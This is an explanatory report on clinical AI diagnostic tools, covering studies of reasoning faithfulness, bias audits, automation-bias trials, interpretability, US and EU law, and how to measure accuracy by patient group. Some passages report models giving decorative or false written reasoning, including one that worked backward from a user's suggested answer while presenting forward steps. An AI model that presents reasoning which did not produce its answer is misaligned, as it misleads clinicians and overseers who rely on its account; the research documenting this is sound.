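If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, damaging the reasoning should make the answer less accurate. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with questions from four medical benchmarks. The researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, reordered steps or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from the damaged text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could have ignored the damaged reasoning and solved the problem again.

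The team also had nine open-weight models answer directly, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher than when it reasoned first.

In a third experiment, they changed a clinical fact in the question, for example by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". Across the 11 open-weight models, the written reasoning omitted the new fact and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about acute mountain sickness, the condition in the original question. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are not in themselves errors. But the reasoning still described the original patient. A model might also take a new fact into account without writing it down, which this experiment could not detect.

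Most of the 14 models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and exam questions often test recall more than reasoning. Written reasoning may matter more when a larger model works on a harder case. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" rather than unfaithful, because text that did not produce an answer can still give a sound argument for it. A doctor can check that argument against the chart, but it does not show that the model weighed the evidence.

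### Stereotypes behind an unchanged answer

A bias audit that compares only answers can miss bias in the reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi added a patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions and compared six models' answers and explanations with those they gave without these details. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). An automated judge flagged unsupported demographic reasoning in 3,128 comparisons. Even if it flagged every comparison in which the answer changed, it also flagged at least 2,031 in which the answer stayed the same, or 47% of all unchanged answers.

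An unsupported explanation can do harm even when the diagnosis is right. If the tool suggests that a patient probably skips his tablets, and nothing in the note supports this, a busy doctor may copy the remark into the record, where the next team will read it.

The 47% is not a reliable rate, however. The judge was GPT-4o mini, no clinician checked its verdicts, and it flagged about 85% of one model's explanations, which suggests it flagged very readily. The researchers also added the same age to many questions, so one question began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The American hospital could get a better figure by having its doctors read the explanations from its own bias audit and mark every statement about the patient that the note does not support.

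### What researchers can see inside a model

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, without relying on the reasons the model states. SHAP, one of the best known, hides parts of the input in many combinations and averages the resulting changes in the model's output. For the chest-pain tool, it might highlight "calf" and "flight". Afolabi and colleagues point out that this shows which inputs influenced the answer but not what association the model had learned between them and the disease.

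Features, like the race-related one in Gemma 2, can also be linked into a chain from question to answer, as researchers at Anthropic did in 2025. They described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with pain under the ribs, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the question never named it, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. This is much stronger evidence of why the model gave its answer than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the features and saw the answer change.

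The same team also found that one of the model's written explanations was false. When a user suggested an answer to a hard maths problem, the model wrote out steps leading to that answer, but the trace showed that it had chosen an intermediate step by working backwards from the suggestion.

These methods do not yet help a doctor at the bedside. The Anthropic team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, while an emergency chart can run to thousands of words. A hospital that rents a commercial model has no access to its internals at all. Even a perfect trace would show only that the model had represented pulmonary embolism and used the information about the calf to reach it, not that the patient has a clot. For now these methods are more useful to developers, who can look for bad shortcuts before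 release, although results are uneven for that purpose too, as Ahsan and Wallace found with Gemma 2.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

An explanation that fails the faithfulness tests might still help a doctor spot a wrong answer. Regulators hoped for this before language models arrived, but the first large trial was disappointing. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard image model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model with and without explanations was not significant, so the trial did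 not show that explanations protected clinicians from the bias.

Explanations from language models look better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from images and a short text. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

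| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% in first place, 80% on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

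Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors judge when the model is wrong, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis. Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect when the team kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although that removed many cases where advice could make a difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the reasoning.

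Both hospitals want a ranked list of five, so the result for ranked lists is a concern for them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make doctors less likely to think of a sixth. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so the percentages in the last column are rough. A live test of the chest-pain tool should still compare the list with other formats.

Citations can mislead in the same way as explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if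 no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations, so some may have called a source supportive because the model's answer had already persuaded them. The study also had no control group that reconsidered its answers without the model.

Two randomised trials measured automation bias by planting errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, held in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and question its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,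 against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Expertise reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when a simulated AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

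A warning about a specific answer may work better than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

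But the researchers had planted those errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. Models may also agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Their measure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because even the same model cited mostly different concepts from one run to the next. It may have only worded the same concepts differently.

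Patients who use a consumer chatbot have less to check an explanation against. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three models' replies to real patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the lay people rated all three models about equally.

### What American law asks

In the United States, software that suggests diagnoses is a medical device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, currently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The software must not analyse images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional, which rules out tools for patients. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely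 primarily on it.

The chest-pain tool could fail several of these conditions. If it analysed the heart tracing itself, and not just the text of the note, it would be a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor treating a patient with a possible aortic dissection has little time to review anything, so the hospital should assume that the FDA may treat the tool as a device.

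The law does not require a vendor to disclose the model's internal reasoning. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A National Law Review article adds the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown. A vendor could supply all of this without any chain of thought. If it did supply one, the text could be fluent yet fail every faithfulness test, and the clinician would still not have the basis of the recommendation.

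A separate federal rule, which the government is now repealing, made some vendors disclose how their tools work. It applies to certified record software, which hospitals rely on to take part in Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software offering a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. Regulators called this disclosure the AI "model card".

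The repeal is part of HTI-5, a final rule from ONC, the federal office for health IT, titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it eliminates the model cards. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

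The model cards covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes, so a hospital that built its own tool from an open-weight model got nothing from them. But they gave buyers information about training data and validation, which matter more for safety than a paragraph of generated reasons. American hospitals still have a duty to look for discrimination in the tools they use, so they should now write the same 31 items into their contracts with vendors.

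### What European law asks

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. For such decisions, Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in advance, and Article 15 lets them ask for it afterwards.

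If a doctor at the Belgian hospital reads the list and then decides, the decision does not rest solely on the tool. The Court of Justice made that position less secure in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling's reach in medicine is unsettled. A hospital that in practice sent home every patient the tool cleared would resemble the bank, and the trials of automation bias suggest that a doctor's nominal review may not change much.

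Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The medical care exception, which the hospital relies on to process health data in prompts, would not be enough.

In February 2025 the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which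 then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The removal test produces an explanation of that kind. The hospital could tell a patient that the tool would have ranked a heart attack first if her troponin had been higher, but it should find this out by running the tool on the altered note, not by asking the model. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct, and only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini changed a male patient into a woman and then gave the same answer as before.

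The AI Act, which takes effect in stages, has its own right to explanation in Article 86. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic tools are high-risk by another route, as medical devices. The annex does list systems for triaging emergency patients, so the Belgian hospital's tool could come under Article 86 if staff used its list to decide whom to see first, but probably not if it only suggested diagnoses to the doctor. If Article 86 did apply, the hospital would have to explain the tool's part in the decision, which is much easier than explaining the model's calculations.

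The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems of both kinds so that users can interpret the output and the people overseeing the systems can stay aware of automation bias.

### Explanation or proof of performance

Some people would make a usable explanation a condition of using these tools. A doctor is responsible for a decision and has to justify it to the patient, which is hard to do if the only reason is that the tool ranked a diagnosis first. An accuracy figure of 90% describes a group of patients and doesn't show which 10% the tool got wrong. A stated reason gives the doctor a chance to notice that the tool misread the note. The review *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026) calls for explanation tools that are validated, specific to the task and usable by clinicians.

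Others would ask for evidence that the model performs well instead. Doctors prescribed aspirin for over seventy years before anyone knew its mechanism, because they could see that it worked. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify an individual decision, and that careful validation protects patients better. The aspirin comparison is imperfect, since a drug stays the same once approved, while a vendor can replace a model overnight and a small change in the wording of the input can alter its answer. These differences justify testing a model more often, but they don't make its explanations of itself more trustworthy.

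The disagreement is about whether an explanation helps a doctor catch an individual error that they would otherwise miss. So far, the evidence that it does is weak. Explanations did not stop Jabbour and colleagues' biased model from misleading clinicians, and radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. In an earlier study that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. A large trial in which reasoning clearly helped doctors reject wrong answers would change this assessment.

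The two hospitals should therefore use the tool only if its measured accuracy is good enough, and treat its explanations as a convenience that must be tested separately. The most useful thing to show beside each diagnosis is probably evidence from the chart rather than the model's reasoning. This could include the troponin results with their times, the sentence about the calf, and any important test that hasn't been done yet. Ordinary software can check that each quoted line is in the note, and a doctor can judge in seconds whether it supports the diagnosis. Showing the evidence also helps the Belgian hospital legally, because its best answer to a claim that the tool made the decision is that a doctor has the evidence on screen and sometimes overrules the tool.

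## Obtaining the sensitive data that bias tests need

If the two hospitals are to trust the chest-pain tool because of its measured accuracy, they have to measure that accuracy for each group of patients, but they may lack the data to do so for ethnicity. In a counterfactual audit, the hospital writes the cases and assigns ethnicity itself, so it doesn't need data on any real patient's ethnicity. But to find out whether the tool misses more heart attacks among its own Black patients than among its other patients, a hospital has to know which patients are Black. This information is often missing or wrong in medical records, and privacy law restricts who may collect, link and share it.

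*Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes a Scottish project that ran into this conflict. The researchers trained models to find 12 problems of old age, such as falls, frailty and delirium, in 2,040 discharge summaries from NHS Lothian, the health service for the Edinburgh area. The bodies responsible for the data did not let them link summaries to patient identifiers, because of the risk of identifying patients. The researchers therefore could not check accuracy by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. They also could not tell which summaries belonged to the same person, so one patient's summaries may have ended up in both the training and the test data and inflated the scores.

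### Article 4a of the AI Act

EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: age, sex, disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The last four are also special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). The Belgian hospital can therefore compare the tool's accuracy by sex or age with only the exception it already needs for the health data in the notes. To compare accuracy by ethnicity, it needs an exception for the ethnicity data as well.

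Developers need ethnicity data to test a system for bias even if the system doesn't use ethnicity, because a postcode can stand in for it. They can find out whether it does only by comparing postcodes with patients' actual ethnicity. Van Bekkum argues that before the AI Act, explicit consent was the only exception in the GDPR itself that suited bias testing, and organisations often could not obtain valid consent. A hospital could also argue that the care exception lets it use ethnicity data to check its own tools, but that is an interpretation.

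The AI Act as passed in 2024 made an express exception only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

Article 4a covers both companies and hospitals. It lets providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct the biases that the AI Act requires them to look for. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a hospital that builds a tool from an open-weight model is also a provider. Everyone else, including a hospital that buys the chest-pain tool, may use the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to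 illegal discrimination. Missing more heart attacks in one ethnic group would clearly be such a bias.

In every case the use must be "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum infers from the Court of Justice's case law that the organisation must define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. "Checking for bias" would be too vague. The Belgian hospital might instead plan to compare how often the tool misses time-critical diagnoses in patients of North African origin and in other patients, using only a sample of records. The European Commission had proposed the weaker word "necessary". The two data protection bodies objected in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the final text kept the stricter standard.

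Six further conditions apply.

| Condition in Article 4a | What the Belgian hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain why invented patients cannot show how often the tool misses real heart attacks |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Keep ethnicity in a separate coded file that the tool cannot read |
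| Strict, documented access by authorised people bound to confidentiality | Name the few staff who may open the file and log each use |
| No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | Give the vendor summary tables only |
| Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| A written record of why the use was strictly necessary | Add the reasons to the hospital's GDPR register |

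The hospital must be able to explain why synthetic data would not work, but it does not have to run a test on such data first.

Two of the conditions are awkward in practice. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", so it is unclear whether a cloud company that stores the ethnicity file counts as an "other party". The hospital can avoid the question by keeping the file on its own computers. It can run the tool on ordinary notes and match the answers to patients' ethnicity afterwards, so the vendor never receives the file. The hospital must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias it found, but each new version of the tool needs a new bias test. The hospital would then have to collect the data again unless it also lawfully holds ethnicity data for another purpose.

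Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it, and it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the European Union has postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The American hospital must already make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. Belgium's anti-discrimination laws still apply to the Belgian hospital, but they do not specify how to test a diagnostic tool.

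The rest of the GDPR also applies, and the EDPB and EDPS expect data protection authorities to supervise these tests. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. According to *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover bias detection.

### What American law allows

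HIPAA has no equivalent of Article 9, and race is not among the identifiers that Safe Harbor removes. The American hospital can therefore use race in tests on its own full records, or give an outside evaluator de-identified records that include race.

Safe Harbor's limits on places and ages hamper tests on rural and very old patients. A three-digit postcode area can include both a city with a heart centre and villages two hours away, so an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the tool does worse for heart attack patients who live far from a hospital and may arrive later. The evaluator can compare patients aged 90 or older with younger ones, but cannot check whether accuracy keeps falling between 90 and 100.

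A limited data set keeps enough detail for both tests, but its records are still PHI. Records de-identified through expert determination are not PHI, and an expert might approve replacing the postcode with a travel time of "under 30 minutes" or "over 90 minutes". However, the expert may refuse to approve the records of the patients the test is about, because a 97-year-old from a village of 300 people is easy to identify.

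De-identification can also change the result of a test. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* reports a test in which GPT-4 searched 539 notes for signs of unstable housing, inside the secure cloud of Providence, an American health system. On de-identified copies, the model found fewer of the true cases, but a larger share of the cases it reported were correct, even when the copies kept their real dates. Information about housing depends heavily on places, so the effect on chest pain is probably smaller, but the American hospital should run the tool on a sample of original notes too.

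### How complete and accurate race data are

The American hospital's bigger problem is data quality. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied records from more than 1,000 American family practices. About 11% of patients never had a usable entry for race. Of the 5.3 million adults who did, 73% had it recorded late, and for more than half the delay was 60 days or longer.

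The team then recreated the check that an auditor could have made just after the first quarter of 2018, when 59% of 1.8 million patients had a recorded race, and compared it with the same check on complete data. Patients whose race was recorded late were older and sicker, so the early check underestimated most rates of illness and testing. Among Hispanic patients, it underestimated the rate of a common diabetes test by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, it found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the figures three years later showed a gap of more than five points. Errors were largest at individual practices, where 13% of estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

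A hospital would probably get its own data sooner, because the study counted the days until an entry reached a national registry. Even so, a bias check three months after the tool's launch could leave out many of the oldest and sickest patients. The hospital should repeat the check on the same patients a year later.

Recorded entries can also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's records with their parents' reports for 4,333 participants in three health systems. The recorded race exactly matched the parents' report for 78% of participants in the best system and 41% in the worst. Such errors arise partly because clerks have sometimes judged patients' race by appearance, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*. It cites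 a study by Klinger and colleagues in which records identified 70.9% of the patients who described themselves as Black, but wrongly labelled only 1.2% of other patients as Black.

Errors like these usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients have a time-critical cause of chest pain, 100 of them are Black, and the tool catches 70% of the Black patients and 90% of the others. With Klinger's error rates, the hospital would record 82 patients as Black, 71 of them correctly. It would measure a sensitivity of about 73% for patients recorded as Black and 89% for the rest, a gap of about 17 points instead of 20. This assumes the errors are random. If clerks recorded race more often for Black patients who visited regularly, and the tool did better on patients with long records, the measured gap could shrink much further.

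The Belgian hospital has less data for bias tests, because Belgian hospitals do not routinely record ethnicity. They usually know a patient's nationality and often the preferred language. A test by nationality would group a woman born in Brussels to Moroccan parents with a woman whose family has always lived there.

### When privacy methods harm small groups

Software that removes names from notes misses some groups' names more often than others'. Ronaghi and colleagues warn about this, citing a study by Xiao and colleagues that tested nine de-identification systems on 100 clinical templates with names inserted. The names varied by sex, race, popularity and decade of popularity. Most systems showed statistically significant performance gaps on most of these traits.

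An average can hide such a gap. If software misses 1% of most patients' names but 3% of Congolese patients' names, and 5% of patients are Congolese, it misses 1.1% overall, even though Congolese patients' names are three times as likely to be left in the notes. The Belgian hospital can check for this without collecting anyone's ethnicity by inserting Congolese, Moroccan, Turkish, Flemish and French names into the same notes and counting the misses.

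The noise that differential privacy adds during training can obscure what a model learns about a small group. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that accuracy held up for majority groups but fell sharply for small ones, in some cases to almost zero. Its explanation is that the signal a model can learn about a group grows roughly with the square root of the group's number of records, while the noise is the same for every group. A group with 10,000 records therefore gives a signal about ten times as strong as a group with 100, so noise that barely affects the first can overwhelm the second.

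The damage is sometimes less severe. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, concluded that the effect on different groups depends heavily on the context. It also found that almost none of the studies had tried methods for protecting small groups, such as giving their records more weight. A developer that offers hospitals a privately trained model should therefore report the model's accuracy for each group with and without the noise.

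Publishing the results of a bias test can expose patients. If a table shows that the tool missed the only Asian patient over 90 with an aortic dissection, anyone who knows such a patient may learn the diagnosis. Groups can easily be this small. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, which tested language models on clinical notes, included a data set with one Asian and two Black participants, so any score for the Asian group would be one person's result.

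Researchers usually hide small cells in their tables. Gosciak and colleagues published only results based on more than ten patients, and the public note collection *SHIELD* replaces every count below ten with "<10". But hiding one cell may not be enough. *SHIELD* lists 710 female patients (51.6%) and 657 male patients (47.7%), which implies a total of about 1,376 and leaves about nine patients in the hidden category. That category only covers patients whose sex was not properly recorded, so nobody is harmed, but the same subtraction in a table of diagnoses by ethnicity could reveal something sensitive. Hiding small cells also harms fairness, because it removes the smallest groups from the published test.

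### Working with incomplete data

A hospital that lacks reliable ethnicity data can estimate it. The method that Gosciak and colleagues tested, BIFSG, combines a patient's first name, surname and address into a probability of belonging to each group. The hospital does not have to assign anyone to a group. To estimate the tool's sensitivity for a group, it takes every patient i who had a time-critical cause and calculates

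sensitivity = Σ pᵢfᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the patient's probability of belonging to the group, and fᵢ is 1 if the tool flagged the patient and 0 if it did not. With three such patients whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a tool that flagged the first and third, the estimate is 1.0 / 1.5, or 67%.

Estimates work much better for some groups than others. In Gosciak and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.936 for Hispanic patients but 0.675 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The estimates brought illness rates closer to the truth on average, but they significantly improved the measured gaps between groups for only three of six health outcomes. The method could reveal a large gap affecting Hispanic patients, but it would be poor evidence that a tool is safe for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

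Estimating ethnicity also leaves out patients whose ethnicity a program cannot predict. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* describes a cancer registry that recorded sex but not ethnicity. The researchers estimated ethnicity from names with a program based on US census, Florida voter and Wikipedia data, and tested their model on 11,576 reports for which the program could make a prediction. A Belgian hospital would need a program suited to Belgian names. Article 9 would still apply, because the Court of Justice applies it to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The hospital would also have to run the program before de-identifying the records, because the program needs names.

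Synthetic records are useful for testing whether a stated ethnicity changes the tool's answer, much as in a counterfactual audit. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the program that generates each patient also assigns the illness. If real heart attacks in one group often begin with symptoms that doctors fail to record, the synthetic patients will probably lack those symptoms too. The problem is worst for small groups, because the generator has few real examples to copy and may leave them out, as Baichuan2-turbo did in its teaching cases. Van Bekkum adds that making representative synthetic data requires a sample of real sensitive data, so a developer may need the legal exception anyway.

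A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold data on people's origins. The hospital could send it coded patient identifiers and a note of whether the tool was right for each patient, and get back only a table of accuracy by group. The hospital would never hold anyone's ethnicity, but it could not identify the patients in the worst-served group and read their notes to find out why the tool failed. Sharing the health data would also need its own legal basis. Van Bekkum thought a provider could probably receive data from such a body, even though the exception forbids the provider from letting others access the data. The bodies that control the data can also refuse to link it, as the Scottish project found.

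Hospitals can instead run the evaluation themselves and share only the totals. Suppose five hospitals each have six patients from one ethnic group who turned out to have a time-critical condition. Each hospital would have to withhold its own result because the group is so small, but together they have 30 patients. An encryption method that reveals only the sum can combine the results while keeping each hospital's figure hidden. The combined result is reliable only if all five hospitals define the group and the diagnosis in the same way. It shows whether the tool has a problem across the five hospitals, but may hide a serious failure at one of them.

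Each hospital also needs computers that can run the model where the records are kept. Providence could run GPT-4 in its own secure cloud, but the secure environment in the Scottish project could not support generative models.

An evaluation inside the hospital still requires a record of patients' ethnicity, and the most accurate way to get it is to ask them. The emergency department is a bad place to do this, since a patient with chest pain may think the answer will affect their treatment. The hospital could ask at a follow-up visit or through its patient portal, explain that it wants to check a tool for bias, let people choose more than one group, and accept a refusal. Patients who died or never came back will be missing, and the tool may have failed some of them. The hospital should measure the tool's accuracy separately for patients whose ethnicity it does not know. If the tool does clearly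 worse for them, the results for the recorded groups may miss a problem.

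## Measuring accuracy in each patient population

A hospital that knows which group each patient belongs to can measure how well the chest-pain tool works in each group. Both hospitals would start with past records, whose outcomes they already know, before any doctor sees the tool's output. An overall figure is not enough, because poor results in a small group barely affect it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, show how low the sensitivity in one group could be for a given overall sensitivity:

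lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (group's share of the patients with the disease)

A tool that catches 90% of all time-critical cases could still miss half of the cases in one patient group, if that group accounts for 20% of these cases and every miss falls in it. If the group accounts for only 10%, the tool could miss all of the group's cases. Such extremes are unlikely, but they are consistent with the overall figure.

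### Writing the plan before the test

The hospital should write the plan before it runs the tool, because anyone who has seen the results can pick the groups and cut-offs that make the tool look good.

The plan first defines the intended patients. "Adults with chest pain" is too narrow, since a fifth of the patients in Wu and colleagues' chest-pain cohort had arrived with another complaint. The Belgian hospital might instead include every adult whom the triage nurse assesses for a possible heart, lung or aortic cause, with notes in French or Dutch. The plan also states when the tool runs. If it runs straight after triage, the test must use only the text written by then, because a note written two hours later may already contain the diagnosis.

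The hospital then chooses its subgroups. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) advise developers and evaluators to identify in advance the groups at risk of worse results, using the medical literature, clinicians and people with relevant experience. This advice is part of the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. For chest pain, the groups would include women, patients over 75, patients who need an interpreter and patients who arrive without chest pain. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use belong on the list too, because Jarrett and colleagues found that mentioning them led to harmful changes in emergency triage answers. After the planned analysis, the hospital should also search for poor results in groups it had not chosen, and label those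 findings exploratory.

Next, the hospital takes every eligible patient from a fixed period, such as the whole of 2025. It should not skip patients with incomplete notes or uncertain diagnoses, who are often the hardest to diagnose. Including every patient also preserves the true share with a time-critical cause, which the predictive values depend on. A patient who came five times should count once, unless the analysis accounts for repeat visits.

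Someone must then determine each patient's true diagnosis, which researchers call the reference standard. Two doctors could read the full record, including the 30 days after the visit, and apply a written definition of each time-critical condition. They should not see the tool's list, because it might influence their judgement. A third doctor can settle disagreements.

Before the test, the hospital freezes everything that can alter an answer: the model version, the prompt, the randomness setting, any guidelines that the software retrieves, and the rule for turning a list into a flag. It should choose that rule using other records, such as those from 2024. The numerical precision at which the hospital stores the model also matters. When Lee and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on textbook triage cases, it was right in 68.9% of cases with 16 bits per parameter and in 43.1% with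 4 bits, a compressed form that saves memory. A hospital that rents its model needs a dated version and a promise from the vendor not to replace it during the test.

The results go into a table with one row per subgroup. Each percentage needs a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The figures here are invented.

| Subgroup | Time-critical cases flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
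|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 75 | 270 of 300 | 90% | 86–93% |
| Women under 75 | 189 of 210 | 90% | 85–93% |
| Women aged 75 or over | 62 of 74 | 84% | 74–90% |
| Patients who needed an interpreter | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |

The last two sensitivities are similar, but only the one for older women suggests a real weakness that needs more data. The one for patients with an interpreter is almost uninformative because it is based on six cases, and a tool that misses half of such cases or one that misses hardly any could have produced it.

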